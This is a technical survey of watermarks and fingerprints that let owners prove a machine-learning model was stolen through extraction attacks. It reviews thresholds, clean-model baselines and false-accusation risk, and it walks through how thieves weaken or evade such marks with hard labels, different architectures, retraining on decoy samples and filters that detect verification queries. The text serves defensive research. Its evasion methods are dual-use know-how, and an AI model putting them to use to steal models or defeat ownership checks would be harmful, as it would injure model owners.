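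The SPICE results probably understate how much the watermark worsens the captions for readers. SPICE counts synonyms from the WordNet dictionary as matches, and He and colleagues take their substitutes from WordNet, so a substitution that a reader would find odd will often not lower the score.

He and colleagues tested different query data, mixed training data and pre-trained copies on translation or summarization, but not on captioning. The watermark would probably survive different query photographs, as it survived different query texts in translation.

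### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which can do much more than caption photographs, join an image encoder to a large language model through a connector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that research on model stealing in computer vision had covered only image classifiers built from convolutional networks, and that stealing large image encoders such as CLIP was a new line of work. The captioning test by He and colleagues is an earlier exception, but few studies have tried to steal a whole vision-language model.

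Much of the recent work on protecting these models uses fingerprints, which identify a model by behaviour it already has, so the owner does not need to retrain it. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that fingerprints designed for text models can fail to distinguish vision-language models that use the same language model, such as Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B, which both use Qwen2. A watermark only in the language model could cause the same problem, because an honest developer who builds on that language model might inherit the watermark.

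**Secret sentences are easy to spot.** *SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) discusses an earlier method that slightly alters an ordinary photograph, such as one of a skier, so that the model describes it as "CVPR conference", the name of a computer vision meeting. It also shows how a thief could avoid this test by running a small open model alongside the stolen one and comparing their answers by shared words and meaning. If the answers differ too much, the thief's service returns the small model's answer. This filter wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of normal queries. It would probably also catch the fixed sentences in DeepTracer and ComMark unless they fit the picture.

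SIF avoids this by keeping the answer relevant. The owner changes each pixel of a photograph by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, so that the model describes the scene normally but favours words from a secret list. The model's weights stay the same. On LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, SIF scored 0.49 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 after compression of the weights, and 0.31 to 0.67 after fine-tuning. The skier method scored 0.40 to 0.79 after compression and 0.00 to 0.49 after fine-tuning.

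Zhao and colleagues assume that the thief has the weights. They tune the altered photographs to one model's internal signals, and their filter relies on another model reacting differently. A copy trained only on the model's answers would have different internal signals, so the fingerprint would probably not carry over to it.

Huang and colleagues also propose DistillTrace, a test for distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's answers. A teacher model tends to assign high probabilities to its student's outputs. The verifier therefore sends the suspect model questions related to the task and measures the probabilities that the suspected teacher assigns to its answers. Easy questions and shared training data can also produce high probabilities, so the verifier compares the result with those of reference models and runs a statistical test. Huang and colleagues report evidence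 of distillation with three training techniques. The owner doesn't need to add a watermark in advance, but has to find suitable reference models.

An owner could also watermark all of a vision-language model's text by slightly biasing it towards secretly chosen words. *VLA-Mark* (2025) does this while protecting the words that carry the picture's content. It is designed to identify text, so whether a copy of the model would inherit the mark is a separate question.

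Evidence from text-only models is mixed. *TextSeal* (2026) found that three text watermarks passed reliably to student models. Its test gives the student the marked training text up to each point and records the student's next-word prediction, so the owner needs that text. *JudgeStealer* (2026) found the opposite when copying a model's ability to judge other models' answers. The victim, Qwen3-32B, had a watermark score of 6.917, well above the detection threshold of 4, but two much smaller copies scored −0.219 and −0.256. The size of the copies and the type of test may explain the difference. Short captions could also be difficult, because a sentence of about nine words leaves little room for a statistical preference to show.

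**Pictures that trigger robot actions.** *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the secret-picture approach to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The owner hides a signal in the image or warps it slightly, and the protected model responds in a way the owner can recognise. Detection confidence was above 99.9% for two protected models, 99.85% for a third, and below 0.1% for clean models. These figures are for detecting the watermark in the protected models themselves, which is easier than finding it in a copy trained on their actions.

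## How strong is the evidence that a suspect model was stolen?

A high watermark success rate is evidence of theft only if clean models rarely reach it. Before accusing anyone, an owner needs clean models' scores on the same samples and a rule for deciding from a suspect model's score whether it was stolen.

### The same score can give opposite verdicts

For DeepTracer, Yang and colleagues classify a model as stolen if it gives the secret label to more than 20% of the watermark samples. Lv and colleagues use a 30% threshold for MEA-Defender. For ComMark, Yang and colleagues also compare the score with a threshold, but they don't give its value.

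Jia and colleagues use a statistical test instead of a fixed threshold. They assume that a clean model outputs the secret label as often as a random guess would (one time in ten on CIFAR-10), and claim ownership if the suspect's rate is higher than that with 95% confidence. Their weakest stolen copy had a rate of 18.74%, and just under 100 queries were enough to claim ownership. That copy would not have been identified as stolen under either DeepTracer's or MEA-Defender's rule.

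The two fixed thresholds can also lead to opposite conclusions. In one DeepTracer experiment, the thief knew how the owner built the grids and which four classes went into them. The thief made identical grids, gave them random labels and trained the stolen copy further on them. Watermark success fell to 27.10%, which counts as theft at a 20% threshold but not at 30%.

A test against chance makes it unlikely that an honest developer's model is flagged through bad luck, but it doesn't protect the developer if the model happens to output the secret label slightly more often than chance. Suppose a clean ten-class model gives that label to 12% of the samples. A test at 95% confidence would wrongly flag it about one time in seven with 100 queries, and nearly nine times in ten with 2,000, because more queries make it easier to distinguish 12% from the 10% expected by chance.

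A clean model can resemble a stolen one. In the DeepTracer experiments, a clean CIFAR-10 model gave the target label to 18.56% of the samples for an older watermark made of unrelated pictures, almost the rate at which Jia and colleagues would claim that a model was stolen. Jia and colleagues' own samples seem safer, since a clean model in the same experiments gave the target label to only 0.91% of them.

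A fixed threshold allows for some resemblance between models, but it can be too high when there are many classes. In the DeepTracer tests, one CIFAR-100 copy with an older watermark based on random noise gave the secret label to 10.03% of the samples, compared with 1.10% for a clean model. This was about nine times the clean rate, but well below the 20% threshold.

### What clean models score on other tasks

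Yang and colleagues ran ComMark's watermark samples through a clean model for each of their seven extra tasks. Each score is a baseline for judging a suspect model, because a model can reach it without having seen the watermark.

| Task | Number of classes | Score from guessing | Clean-model floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video actions | 101 | 0.99% | 0.85% |
| Speech commands | 35 | 2.86% | 2.57% |
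| City noises | 10 | 10.00% | 8.90% |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 25.00% | 24.07% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 50.00% | 48.80% |
| Garment pictures | None | None | SSIM 0.2569 |
| Captions | None | None | BLEU-4 0.0711 |

Both text classifiers and the autoencoder exceed 0.20 without any watermark, so an owner who applied DeepTracer's threshold to ComMark's samples would wrongly accuse all three. The film-review model would also exceed the 30% threshold.

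The classifiers' floors are close to the guessing rates, probably because some samples already belong to the target class and the clean model labels those correctly. ComMark's samples are ordinary inputs with some detail removed, so they still belong to a real class. If the secret target class is "positive" and half the reviews are positive, an accurate clean model will give that label to about half the samples.

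An owner could avoid this by building watermark samples only from classes other than the secret label. For IMDB, that would leave the negative reviews, which a clean model should seldom call positive, given its overall accuracy of 89.30%. The stolen copy's score would also be easier to interpret. It gave the secret label to 72.70% of the samples, so even if it labeled every positive review as positive, it must have done the same for at least 45% of the negative ones.

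### Why 20% fails with four classes

DeepTracer comes with a formula for the risk of a false accusation. For n watermark samples, K classes and a threshold T, it gives the probability that a clean model reaches the threshold:

P(X ≥ nT) = Σ C(n, k) (1/K)ᵏ (1 − 1/K)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from nT to n

X is the number of samples that get the secret label, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With 2,000 samples and ten classes, random guessing gives the secret label to 200 samples on average, with a standard deviation of about 13, so the threshold of 400 is far above what guessing would produce.

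AG News has four classes, so guessing gives 500 hits on average, with a standard deviation of about 19, while the threshold is still 400. By the same formula, a clean model would stay below the threshold less than one time in a million, so it would almost certainly be accused. With five classes, guessing gives exactly 400 hits on average, so about half of all guessing models would reach the threshold.

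The watermark is also less secret when the task has only four classes. Part of DeepTracer's security argument is that an outsider cannot easily guess the four source classes, because there are 210 ways to choose four classes out of ten. With only four classes to choose from, there is one way, so a thief who knows the method also knows the source classes. On CIFAR-10, a thief who knew the source classes cut watermark success to 27.10%.

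A better threshold depends on the number of classes. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) uses such a threshold for classifiers that represent each input as a very long list of numbers. The owner sends the suspect model 50 watermark samples, and the formula above gives the smallest number of matches that a guessing model would reach less than 1% of the time. The first three rows below come from that paper. The last two apply the same formula to the class counts of AG News and IMDB.

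| Number of classes | Matches needed out of 50 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 7 | 14% |
| 10 | 11 | 22% |
| 6 | 16 | 32% |
| 4 | 21 | 42% |
| 2 | 34 | 68% |

For each dataset, the researchers also ran 36,000 checks on models that were either clean or watermarked with a different secret key, so every check should have come out negative. On handwritten digits, 0.925% wrongly came out positive, compared with the 0.935% the formula predicts.

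The stolen text models in the DeepTracer and ComMark tests would pass these stricter thresholds. DeepTracer's AG News copy gave the secret label to 81.70% of the samples, and ComMark's copies scored 73.00% on AG News and 72.70% on IMDB. So the 20% rule is wrong for these tasks, but the individual findings could still be right.

### DeepTracer's answer to the few-classes problem

To address the objection that clean models might guess the label, Yang and colleagues use a filter that keeps the owner's clean model at 0%, whatever the number of classes.

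A competitor's model is a different network and may disagree with the owner's clean model on these odd mixtures. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues tested nine kinds of model that lacked the owner's watermark. A model trained on similar photographs from another collection scored 0.87%, and one trained with CutMix, a common technique that pastes part of one picture into another, scored 4.50%. The highest score was 7.64%, still well below 20%, for a model carrying a DeepTracer watermark with different source classes and a different target. Retraining with other random seeds gave similar results.

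They report no such check for any other task, and the table of their speech, text, image-generation and captioning results has no column for a clean model. The CIFAR-10 results make it plausible that filtering also keeps clean models' scores low on AG News. But every AG News mixture includes the target topic, so a second clean model could easily score higher than 7.64%.

### Counting clean models instead of queries

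The formula treats the 2,000 answers as independent trials, but they all come from one model, whose biases affect every answer. If a clean film-review model tends to answer "positive" whenever adjectives are missing, it will do so across the whole set, and sending more samples will only confirm that bias.

*SHield* (2026), which describes a watermark for 3D scenes that move, shows how much this matters. Its researchers ran 1,600 checks that should have been negative, 20 on each of 80 models, and found no false positives. With no false positives in m independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as:

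1 − 0.05^(1/m), at 95% confidence

Counting all 1,600 checks gives an upper limit of 0.19%. But the 20 checks on each model are related, so it's fairer to count the 80 models, which gives 3.68%. Those models came from only 16 scenes, and counting scenes raises the limit to 17.07%.

The same arithmetic applies to the ownership watermarks. Lv and colleagues chose their 30% threshold after testing 200 clean and 200 watermarked models on samples that mixed classes in the wrong way. No model gave the same wrong label to 30% or more of these samples. For the clean models, this puts the false-accusation rate below about 1.5%, provided that the 200 models resemble those a competitor might build. But the tasks they name all involve images and at least ten classes, and they apply the same threshold to AG News, which is text and has only four classes. A clean model should still rarely choose their target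 label there, "Business", because it is not one of the two source topics.

ComMark's results are averages over five runs. If five clean models all stayed below some threshold, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 45%, however many samples each model received. The rate is probably much lower, but five models are too few to establish that. To bring this upper limit below 1%, an owner would need to test 299 clean models without a false positive.

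### How much of the watermark survived above the floor

A clean-model floor also changes the estimate of how much of the watermark a copy kept. The simplest measure divides the stolen model's score by the victim's. A better one subtracts the floor from both:

retention above the floor = (stolen − clean) ÷ (victim − clean)

A result of 0 means the copy does no better than a clean model, and 1 means it does as well as the victim. The table applies both measures to Yang and colleagues' results for ComMark.

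| Task | Stolen ÷ victim | Retention above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| City noises | 94% | 93% |
| Speech commands | 91% | 90% |
| Captions | 87% | 86% |
| Video actions | 86% | 86% |
| News topics | 76% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 73% | 47% |
| Garment pictures | 70% | 60% |

Correcting for clean models' scores hardly matters for sound, video and captions, where those scores are close to zero. On film reviews, though, the copy kept less than half of what the watermark had added. The evidence can still be strong when retention is low. On 1,000 film reviews, a guessing model would get about 500 hits, give or take 16, while the stolen copy would get about 727.

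DeepTracer's results need the same correction, but nobody can make it properly without clean models. For the autoencoder, the simple ratio is 81%. Retention would be 74% if a clean autoencoder scored 0.2569 on DeepTracer's samples, as one did on ComMark's, and 61% if it scored 0.5.

### Similarity scores have no guessing rate

SSIM and BLEU-4 have no fixed guessing rate, unlike a classifier with K classes, which guesses correctly one time in K. The owner therefore has to measure how many clean models score. These models should differ in design and training data, as competitors' models would, and should all be tested on the same watermark samples. The owner then sets the cut-off above the highest average score among them.

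Diffusion models offer a partial precedent for estimating the risk of a false match. According to Qi and colleagues, WatermarkDM, which makes a model return a chosen picture, sets its SSIM threshold by scoring ordinary pictures against the chosen one and picking a value that fewer than one in a million should pass. This accounts for variation between pictures, but does little to account for a model whose pictures all happen to resemble the chosen one. SleeperMark hides bits instead, so the risk can be calculated directly if each bit of an unmarked picture matches by chance half the time.

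Another approach compares each watermark sample with its own plain version. *Holmes* (2025), on protecting large vision models that owners have adapted to their own data, sets out the test as follows:

H₀: μ_S = μ_B + τ

H₁: μ_S > μ_B + τ

Here μ_S is the probability that the suspect model gives the secret label to a watermark sample, μ_B is the same probability for the unmarked original, and τ is a margin between 0 and 1. The owner claims the model only if the data reject H₀.

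This would suit ComMark, because each of its samples has an uncompressed version. A positive film review gets the label "positive" with or without its adjectives, so it would no longer count as a success. The owner could also replace the probabilities with similarity scores. If a black background raises the SSIM between an autoencoder's output and the secret picture, it should do so for both versions of the input, so the effect would largely cancel. DeepTracer's grids have no plain version, but an owner could compare them with grids made from other classes.

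Clean models would still be needed to choose τ. Removing adjectives may itself push a clean sentiment model towards one label, and the test would detect that shift just as it detects a watermark.

### A perfect watermark in a useless copy

High watermark success can also mislead when the copy performs its task poorly. On ComMark's traffic-sign task, copies made with the Knockoff attack had 100% watermark success but were under 5% accurate. Across all six attacks on that task, watermark success was at least 98.54%, but no copy was more than 30.10% accurate.

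On CIFAR-100, a copy of a ComMark-watermarked model made by hard-label distillation had a watermark success rate of 75.88%, even though its accuracy was 0.98%, no better than guessing. But a copy of a DeepTracer-watermarked model, trained with too high a learning rate, had 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% watermark success.

Neither result is much evidence of whether a useful copy would keep the watermark, so researchers should set a minimum accuracy before counting a copy as stolen. The paired test would also help, because a network that always answers "frog" gives the same answer for a watermark sample and its plain version. The tests on sound, text, pictures and captions mostly avoid this problem. Among ComMark's copies of the five extra classifiers, the largest accuracy loss was 3.62 percentage points, on video.

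### When the owner is the one who cheats

Most research assumes that an honest owner is accusing a thief, but *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) considers an accuser who tries to claim a model that somebody else trained independently. Time stamps can settle the dispute if a thief forges a watermark after seeing the owner's model, because the forgery will have the later date. They don't help if the accuser prepares a false claim in advance that will fit models other people haven't built yet.

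A false ownership claim would be easy to make on tasks with few classes. An accuser could collect 2,000 positive film reviews, delete the small words and commit to "positive" as the secret label. Nearly any competent sentiment model would then appear to contain the watermark. A dishonest owner could also reverse DeepTracer's filter and keep only the samples to which clean models already assign the secret label.

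A judge can prevent both tricks. Adi and colleagues' protocol requires the judge to check that the secret labels are wrong for the samples, which would rule out the positive reviews. The judge could also choose other clean models to run the samples through, instead of relying on the one the owner used for filtering.

### What the tests outside image classification leave out

Both Yang papers test their watermarks much more thoroughly on image classifiers than on other tasks.

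| Check | DeepTracer, image classifiers | DeepTracer, other tasks | ComMark, image classifiers | ComMark, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-model score | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rival watermarks | Nine | None | Six | None |
| Stealing attacks | Several, with soft and hard labels | Knockoff only | Three, with soft and hard labels | One, not named |
| Copy with a different design | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
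| Attacks on the weights | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, transfer learning | None | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantization | Fine-tuning, pruning |
| Spread between runs | No | No | No | No |

Quantization here means storing the weights with fewer bits.

The most serious gap is the lack of comparisons with rival watermarks, because without them we can't tell whether the watermarks survived because of their new designs. Older designs sometimes do as well on images. In ComMark's traffic-sign tests, the abstract-image watermark of Adi and colleagues scored 100% on a soft-label Knockoff copy that was 79.45% accurate. On Fashion MNIST, the watermark made of unrelated pictures scored 96.17% after Jacobian-based augmentation, compared with 91.65% for DeepTracer.

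A plain watermark might therefore also survive in a small captioner or autoencoder. Jia and colleagues found some evidence against this for speech, where a plain watermark on spoken commands almost vanished from the stolen model. The DeepTracer and ComMark papers include no such comparison for text, generated pictures or captions.

The missing attacks matter because the choice of attack can change the result a great deal. On CIFAR-100, DeepTracer's success on soft-label copies was 100% after Knockoff and 37.25% after Jacobian-based augmentation. DeepTracer's tests on other tasks use only Knockoff, the more favourable of the two. Reporting the spread between runs would matter just as much, because Jia and colleagues' results for spoken commands varied widely. A single figure for a stolen captioner doesn't show whether another copy would score about the same.

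## Where is the approach hard to apply?

A watermark can pass to a stolen model only through the victim's answers, so anything that limits those answers weakens the owner's evidence. For example, a service may return only the top class, or a thief may want only a few of the classes. Researchers have tested secret-answer watermarks under these conditions only on image classifiers. Those results suggest what might go wrong in speech, text, image-generation and captioning models, but they cannot replace tests on those models.

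### When the service returns only the top class

A hard label hides most of the trace that a watermark leaves in ordinary answers. Suppose the secret answer is "frog", and a thief sends the victim a photograph of a horse that shares some features with the owner's watermark samples. A clean model might give "frog" a probability of 1%, and the watermarked model 15%. A thief who receives soft labels trains the copy to reproduce that difference. With hard labels, both models answer "horse", and the watermark shows only in the rare pictures for which "frog" is the top answer.

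Lv and colleagues give much the same reason for MEA-Defender's failure under hard labels. Their watermark moves the victim's decision boundaries, where the top answer changes from one class to another, and probabilities reveal more about those boundaries than hard labels do. They add that hard labels generally produce poorer copies, which is why most designs assume soft labels.

The table shows how much the thief and the owner each lose when the service switches to hard labels. Yang and colleagues tested DeepTracer and MEA-Defender, and Mei and colleagues tested T2S.

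| Design | Dataset | Attack | Copy accuracy, soft | Copy accuracy, hard | Watermark success, soft | Watermark success, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEA-Defender | CIFAR-10 | Knockoff | 69.50% | 67.38% | 92.15% | 36.17% |
| MEA-Defender | CIFAR-10 | Jacobian-based | 64.15% | 53.52% | 80.12% | 54.50% |
| DeepTracer | CIFAR-10 | Knockoff | 75.87% | 67.01% | 98.75% | 74.70% |
| DeepTracer | CIFAR-10 | Jacobian-based | 66.32% | 57.98% | 82.05% | 77.10% |
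| DeepTracer | CIFAR-100 | Knockoff | 31.44% | 34.18% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| DeepTracer | CIFAR-100 | Jacobian-based | 25.71% | 14.07% | 37.25% | 31.50% |
| T2S | CIFAR-10 | Knockoff | 86.87% | 82.01% | 99.87% | 97.56% |
| T2S | CIFAR-100 | Knockoff | 65.27% | 59.49% | 95.42% | 68.68% |
| T2S | Tiny ImageNet | Knockoff | 48.46% | 36.39% | 93.93% | 90.40% |

Returning only the top class (a hard label) makes copies worse in most cases, but not always by enough to deter a thief. The T2S copies lost only about five points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and six on CIFAR-100.

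Lv and colleagues may judge their own design too harshly. In these tests, MEA-Defender's watermark stayed above their 30% threshold on CIFAR-10, while a clean model scored only 2.01%. DeepTracer's lowest figure, 31.50%, comes from a copy with 14.07% accuracy, against 50.72% for its victim, so few people would want that copy. DeepTracer's 74.70% on CIFAR-10 is better evidence because that copy kept most of the victim's performance.

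T2S handles this problem best so far. The owner simulates a thief that learns from soft labels, but the watermark also survived real thefts that used hard labels. CIFAR-100 remains difficult, but the next best method there, SSW, reached only 34.75%. SSW also simulates a thief, but uses the simulated copy to adjust the watermark samples.

T2S needs a lot of memory to run quickly. Processing 1,000 pictures at a time instead of 100 cuts a pass through CIFAR-10 from 425 to 137 seconds, but it takes 17.6 GB on the graphics card, even for a fairly small network. Mei and colleagues recommend T2S for models of moderate size that run on edge devices, such as cameras and factory equipment. Transcription services and captioners, which return only text, would benefit most from a method that still works with hard labels, but Mei and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

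### When the thief takes only part of the model

Yang and colleagues used up to 40 million queries to steal a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by DeepTracer. With 0.2 million queries, the copy gave the secret answer to 31.45% of the watermark samples. With one million, it gave the secret answer to 93.50% of them and was 74.65% accurate. More queries barely improved its accuracy.

The paper's largest collection has about 1.3 million pictures, so the larger query budgets probably count the same pictures several times. If so, the watermark may be weak at 0.2 million queries because the copy had not finished training. T2S reached 99.87% with only 50,000 queries, but those were the victim's own training pictures, which few thieves would have.

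A thief may also want to copy only some of the victim model's abilities. Yang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, with a thief who avoided the four source classes. When the thief stole ten of the 1,000 classes, the copy was 74.20% accurate and watermark success was 27.60%. With several hundred classes, accuracy fell to 43.46% and watermark success rose to 89.65%, probably because the extra classes contained more of the features that make up the grids.

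The target class could be a bigger problem than the source classes. If the thief builds a network with only ten possible answers and the target class is not among them, the copy can never give it as an answer. Ten classes picked at random from 1,000 would leave out any particular class 99% of the time. An owner who expects this could embed several watermarks with different target classes, which would reduce accuracy somewhat, or look for an unusual pattern in the answers the copy can still give.

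The approach is harder to apply against thieves who have correct labels of their own. Mei and colleagues trained smaller networks on a mixture of the victim's probabilities and the true labels, to imitate an owner who compresses a model before releasing it. On CIFAR-10, the small network was 90.18% accurate, slightly better than its victim, and watermark success fell to 73.87%, with a spread of 18.85 points between runs. On CIFAR-100, watermark success was 80.67%. A thief with the whole labelled training set would have little reason to steal, but one with a modest collection could use it to dilute the watermark, much as human translations dilute a watermark based on a preference for certain words.

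### When the copy has a different design

The thief chooses the copy's architecture, which may process images quite differently from the victim model's. For example, convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, while vision transformers cut it into patches and relate every patch to every other.

| Design | Dataset | Victim | Copy | Copy accuracy | Watermark success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
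| DeepTracer | ImageNet | DenseNet-161, convolutional | ViT, transformer | 23.83% | 72.05% |
| DeepTracer | ImageNet | ViT, transformer | ResNet-50, convolutional | 29.67% | 81.95% |
| T2S | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, convolutional | ViT-s, transformer | 70.81% | 80.53% |
| T2S | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, convolutional | MobileViT-s, mixed | 83.04% | 85.20% |
| T2S | Tiny ImageNet | MobileViT-s, mixed | ResNet-18, convolutional | 53.46% | 96.60% |

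The two ImageNet copies are poor evidence because both were more than 40 points less accurate than their victims, which were 64.46% and 75.94% accurate. Mei and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture do not directly affect T2S. That seems too strong, since a ResNet-18 copy of a CIFAR-10 victim kept 99.87% of the watermark samples, while the MobileViT copy of the same victim had similar accuracy but kept 85.20%. Both rates are still far above what a clean model would produce.

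Copying a model into an ordinary convolutional network can weaken its watermark more than copying it into a transformer. Yang and colleagues used the same CIFAR-10 queries to train copies with five designs, and measured how often each copy gave DeepTracer's secret answer. The rate was 83.45% with the victim's own design, 71.45% with AlexNet, 58.50% with VGG-16, 51.65% with ResNet-18 and 42.30% with DenseNet-161. All five copies were between 81% and 84% accurate, so the thief could weaken the watermark with almost no loss of accuracy.

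The query images mattered more than the network. When a thief again used DenseNet-161 but queried with Tiny ImageNet, watermark success was 99.70% and accuracy was 78.98%. The most dangerous thief in these tests therefore has a deep network and images similar to the victim's training data, and lacks only the labels needed to train a model without stealing.

MEA-Defender also works less well when the victim and the copy have different architectures, though the effect is smaller. Lv and colleagues tested every pairing of three architectures on CIFAR-10. Watermark success averaged 72.10% when the architectures matched and 64.04% when they differed, and the lowest figure was 54.95%.

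Unusual training settings helped the thief less. In the DeepTracer tests, a high learning rate with an uncommon optimiser cut watermark success to 17.15%, but the copy was only 39.21% accurate. Stealing again from the stolen copy did not remove the watermark. After two thefts with different architectures, the second using hard labels, the final copy was 70.76% accurate and gave the secret answer 89.30% of the time.

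### When the thief knows the method

DeepTracer is a published method, so a thief may know that its watermark samples are grids of four pictures. Yang and colleagues tested a thief who made such grids from random classes, gave them random labels and trained the stolen copy further on them. Watermark success fell steeply but levelled off above 40%. When the thief also knew the four source classes, it was 27.10%, which passes a 20% threshold but not a 30% one.

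Yang and colleagues tested whether a thief could find those classes by repeating the owner's selection procedure on the stolen model. The thief identified two of the four classes using the CIFAR-10 training pictures, one using CIFAR-100 pictures, and none using pictures from STL-10, another small collection. They also saw nothing unusual in how the watermarked model classified ordinary pictures from the source classes.

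Neither test tries the more obvious approach of querying the victim with grids. A ten-class model has only 210 possible sets of four source classes, or 5,040 arrangements if the order of the pictures matters. Ten queries for each arrangement would come to about 50,000, no more than an ordinary theft uses in the T2S tests. A set of grids that kept getting an answer that matches none of the four pictures would stand out.

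With 100 classes there are 3.9 million sets, so the search takes much more computation. An owner of a small classifier could enlarge the search by also keeping the layout secret, or could add a loss like MEA-Defender's evasion loss, which trains the model to give normal answers to similar mixtures. Lv and colleagues tested this kind of search with a thief who mixed pictures from every pair of classes in several ways but did not know the owner's exact mixing method, and the real source pair did not stand out. When a thief trained a copy on mixtures with deliberately wrong labels, MEA-Defender's watermark success rate was still 60.67% if the training happened during the theft and 68.15% if it happened afterwards.

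Thieves can also combine attacks. Lukas and colleagues found that no single attack removed all eleven of the early watermarks they surveyed, but combinations did, and the resulting models stayed accurate. Designers have tested newer watermarks against some combinations. When Lv and colleagues stole a CIFAR-10 model and then removed 80% of the copy's weights, accuracy fell to 63.14% and watermark success was 78.6%. These results are promising, but the designers chose the combinations themselves, and an outside team trying to break the watermark might choose others.

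### When the model has no classes

Many useful models predict a number, write a sentence or control a machine. In *Yes We can*, Lounici, Njeh and colleagues watermarked models of all three kinds. One predicts how much a customer will spend in an online shop, another translates English into French, and a third balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right.

The table shows one of the three methods tested for making the secret inputs. In this method, the owner selects inputs that are unusual but not entirely random. For the spending model, a lower score is better.

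| Model | Secret input | Ordinary score, clean | Ordinary score, watermarked | Secret-input score, clean | Secret-input score, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (error) | Customer record with one extreme value | 1.67 | 1.67 | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| Translation (BLEU) | Spanish or Turkish words | 40.5 | 38.9 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Cart and pole (accuracy) | State of the cart with one extreme value | 100% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

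All three models learned their watermarks with little or no loss on the ordinary task. Deciding whether a suspect model has the watermark is harder, especially for the spending model, because a predicted number is rarely exactly right. Lounici and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the error over k secret inputs, where f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction and yᵢ is the secret number:

RMSE = √[(1/k) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²]

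MAPE = (100/k) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ÷ yᵢ

RMSE is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. MAPE is the average error as a percentage of the correct value. The researchers divided the range of the model's outputs on secret inputs, from 1 to 25, into 25 steps to set the cut-offs. A suspect model counts as watermarked if its RMSE is at most 24/25 = 0.96 or its MAPE is at most 0.96/25 = 3.84%.

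The two rules can conflict in either direction. Suppose a suspect model reproduces 99 of 100 secret numbers exactly and predicts 15 for the last one, which should be 25. Its RMSE of 1.0 just misses the cut-off for being flagged, but its MAPE is only 0.4%, well within the cut-off. If every secret number is 10 and the suspect always predicts 10.5, its RMSE of 0.5 gets it flagged but its MAPE of 5% does not.

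In the experiments, when a simulated thief screened out suspicious inputs, one watermark still counted as present by RMSE but not by MAPE. Its MAPE was already 3.8% before any attack, which left almost no margin. Lounici and colleagues suggest using MAPE for the ordinary task and RMSE for the watermark. Whichever metric the owner uses, they need to choose it before testing anyone's model, because otherwise they could report the one that supports the accusation.

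Using more secret inputs also does not strengthen the evidence in the usual way. Both metrics are averages, so a few very good predictions can offset bad ones, and the cut-offs are the same for 100 inputs as for 10,000. An owner could instead count the predictions that fall within a fixed distance of the secret number. This would restore a success rate that the owner could compare with the rate for clean models.

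The pole-balancing model has the opposite difficulty. It has only two actions, so guessing is right half the time, and the owner needed about 75 matches in 100. In two of the three versions, fewer than ten rounds of retraining removed the watermark, while the original training took roughly 400. In the third version, whose secret inputs were made by altering part of a real state, retraining first cut the model's ordinary score from 100% to 30%, and the thief needed 70 to 90 rounds to restore it. Lounici and colleagues count that attack as a failure because of the extra training.

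None of these experiments tested a copy trained on the watermarked model's answers, and the spending watermark would probably not carry over to one. The spending model adds up the results of many decision trees, which compare values in the customer's record with cut-points. A copy trained on ordinary customers would have no cut-points near the extreme secret value, so it would treat that value like the highest ordinary one. Decision trees also have no layers of representations for a coupling loss to act on, and they can't be adjusted with gradients, as T2S requires.

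### Encoders and graphs

Lv and colleagues used SimCLR for encoders, which return a representation instead of a class. SimCLR trains a model without labels by pulling together the representations of two altered versions of the same picture and pushing apart those of different pictures.

The watermark survived well on the stolen encoders. On Fashion MNIST, the copies gave the secret result for 86.99% of samples after distillation and 93.29% after StolenEncoder, an attack built for encoders. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 85.97% and 71.19%. All four copies were within one percentage point of their victims' accuracy. In a separate test on a larger encoder, a copy with the victim's design scored 79.84% and one with a different design scored 84.16%.

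The owner may still have trouble checking a suspect service. Companies usually put their own classifier on top of an encoder, and a service that recognises flowers will never answer "bird", whatever its encoder does. Lv and colleagues describe an earlier scheme, SSL-WM, that gives all watermark samples nearly the same representation, so any classifier built on top should treat them alike, whichever classes it has. But they count SSL-WM among the watermarks that offer limited protection against model stealing, so it does not yet solve the problem for stolen copies.

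Yang and colleagues leave encoders, graph tasks, diffusion models and large language models to future work. For the last two, owners have mostly used other kinds of watermark. Graph models process items and the links between them, such as the atoms in a molecule or the accounts in a payment network. For molecules, an owner could place four small graphs side by side as one input, which is simpler than joining four sentences. In a payment network, the model's output for each account depends partly on the account's neighbours, so the verifier would have to add accounts and links to a network that the suspect company controls, which the company might not allow.

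### When the operator recognises the test

If a thief's service filters out queries that look like ownership tests, the watermark is still in the model but the verifier cannot reach it. Li, Wang and Zhu, in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack*, propose a score for how well a watermark withstands this:

score = 2 × (1 − AUC of the best filter)

AUC is the probability that the filter rates a random watermark sample as more suspicious than a random ordinary query. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a score of 1, while a perfect filter gives an AUC of 1 and a score of 0. Owners can't be sure they have tried the best filter, so any score they measure is an upper limit on the score against that filter.

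Samples with visible marks are the most exposed to filtering. Yang and colleagues ran two general-purpose outlier detectors against DeepTracer's grids, and the detectors caught at most 37.12% of the grids on the victim models and 16.10% on stolen ones. But neither detector was trained on grids. A grid has sharp seams down the middle and across it, so a filter trained on examples would probably do much better.

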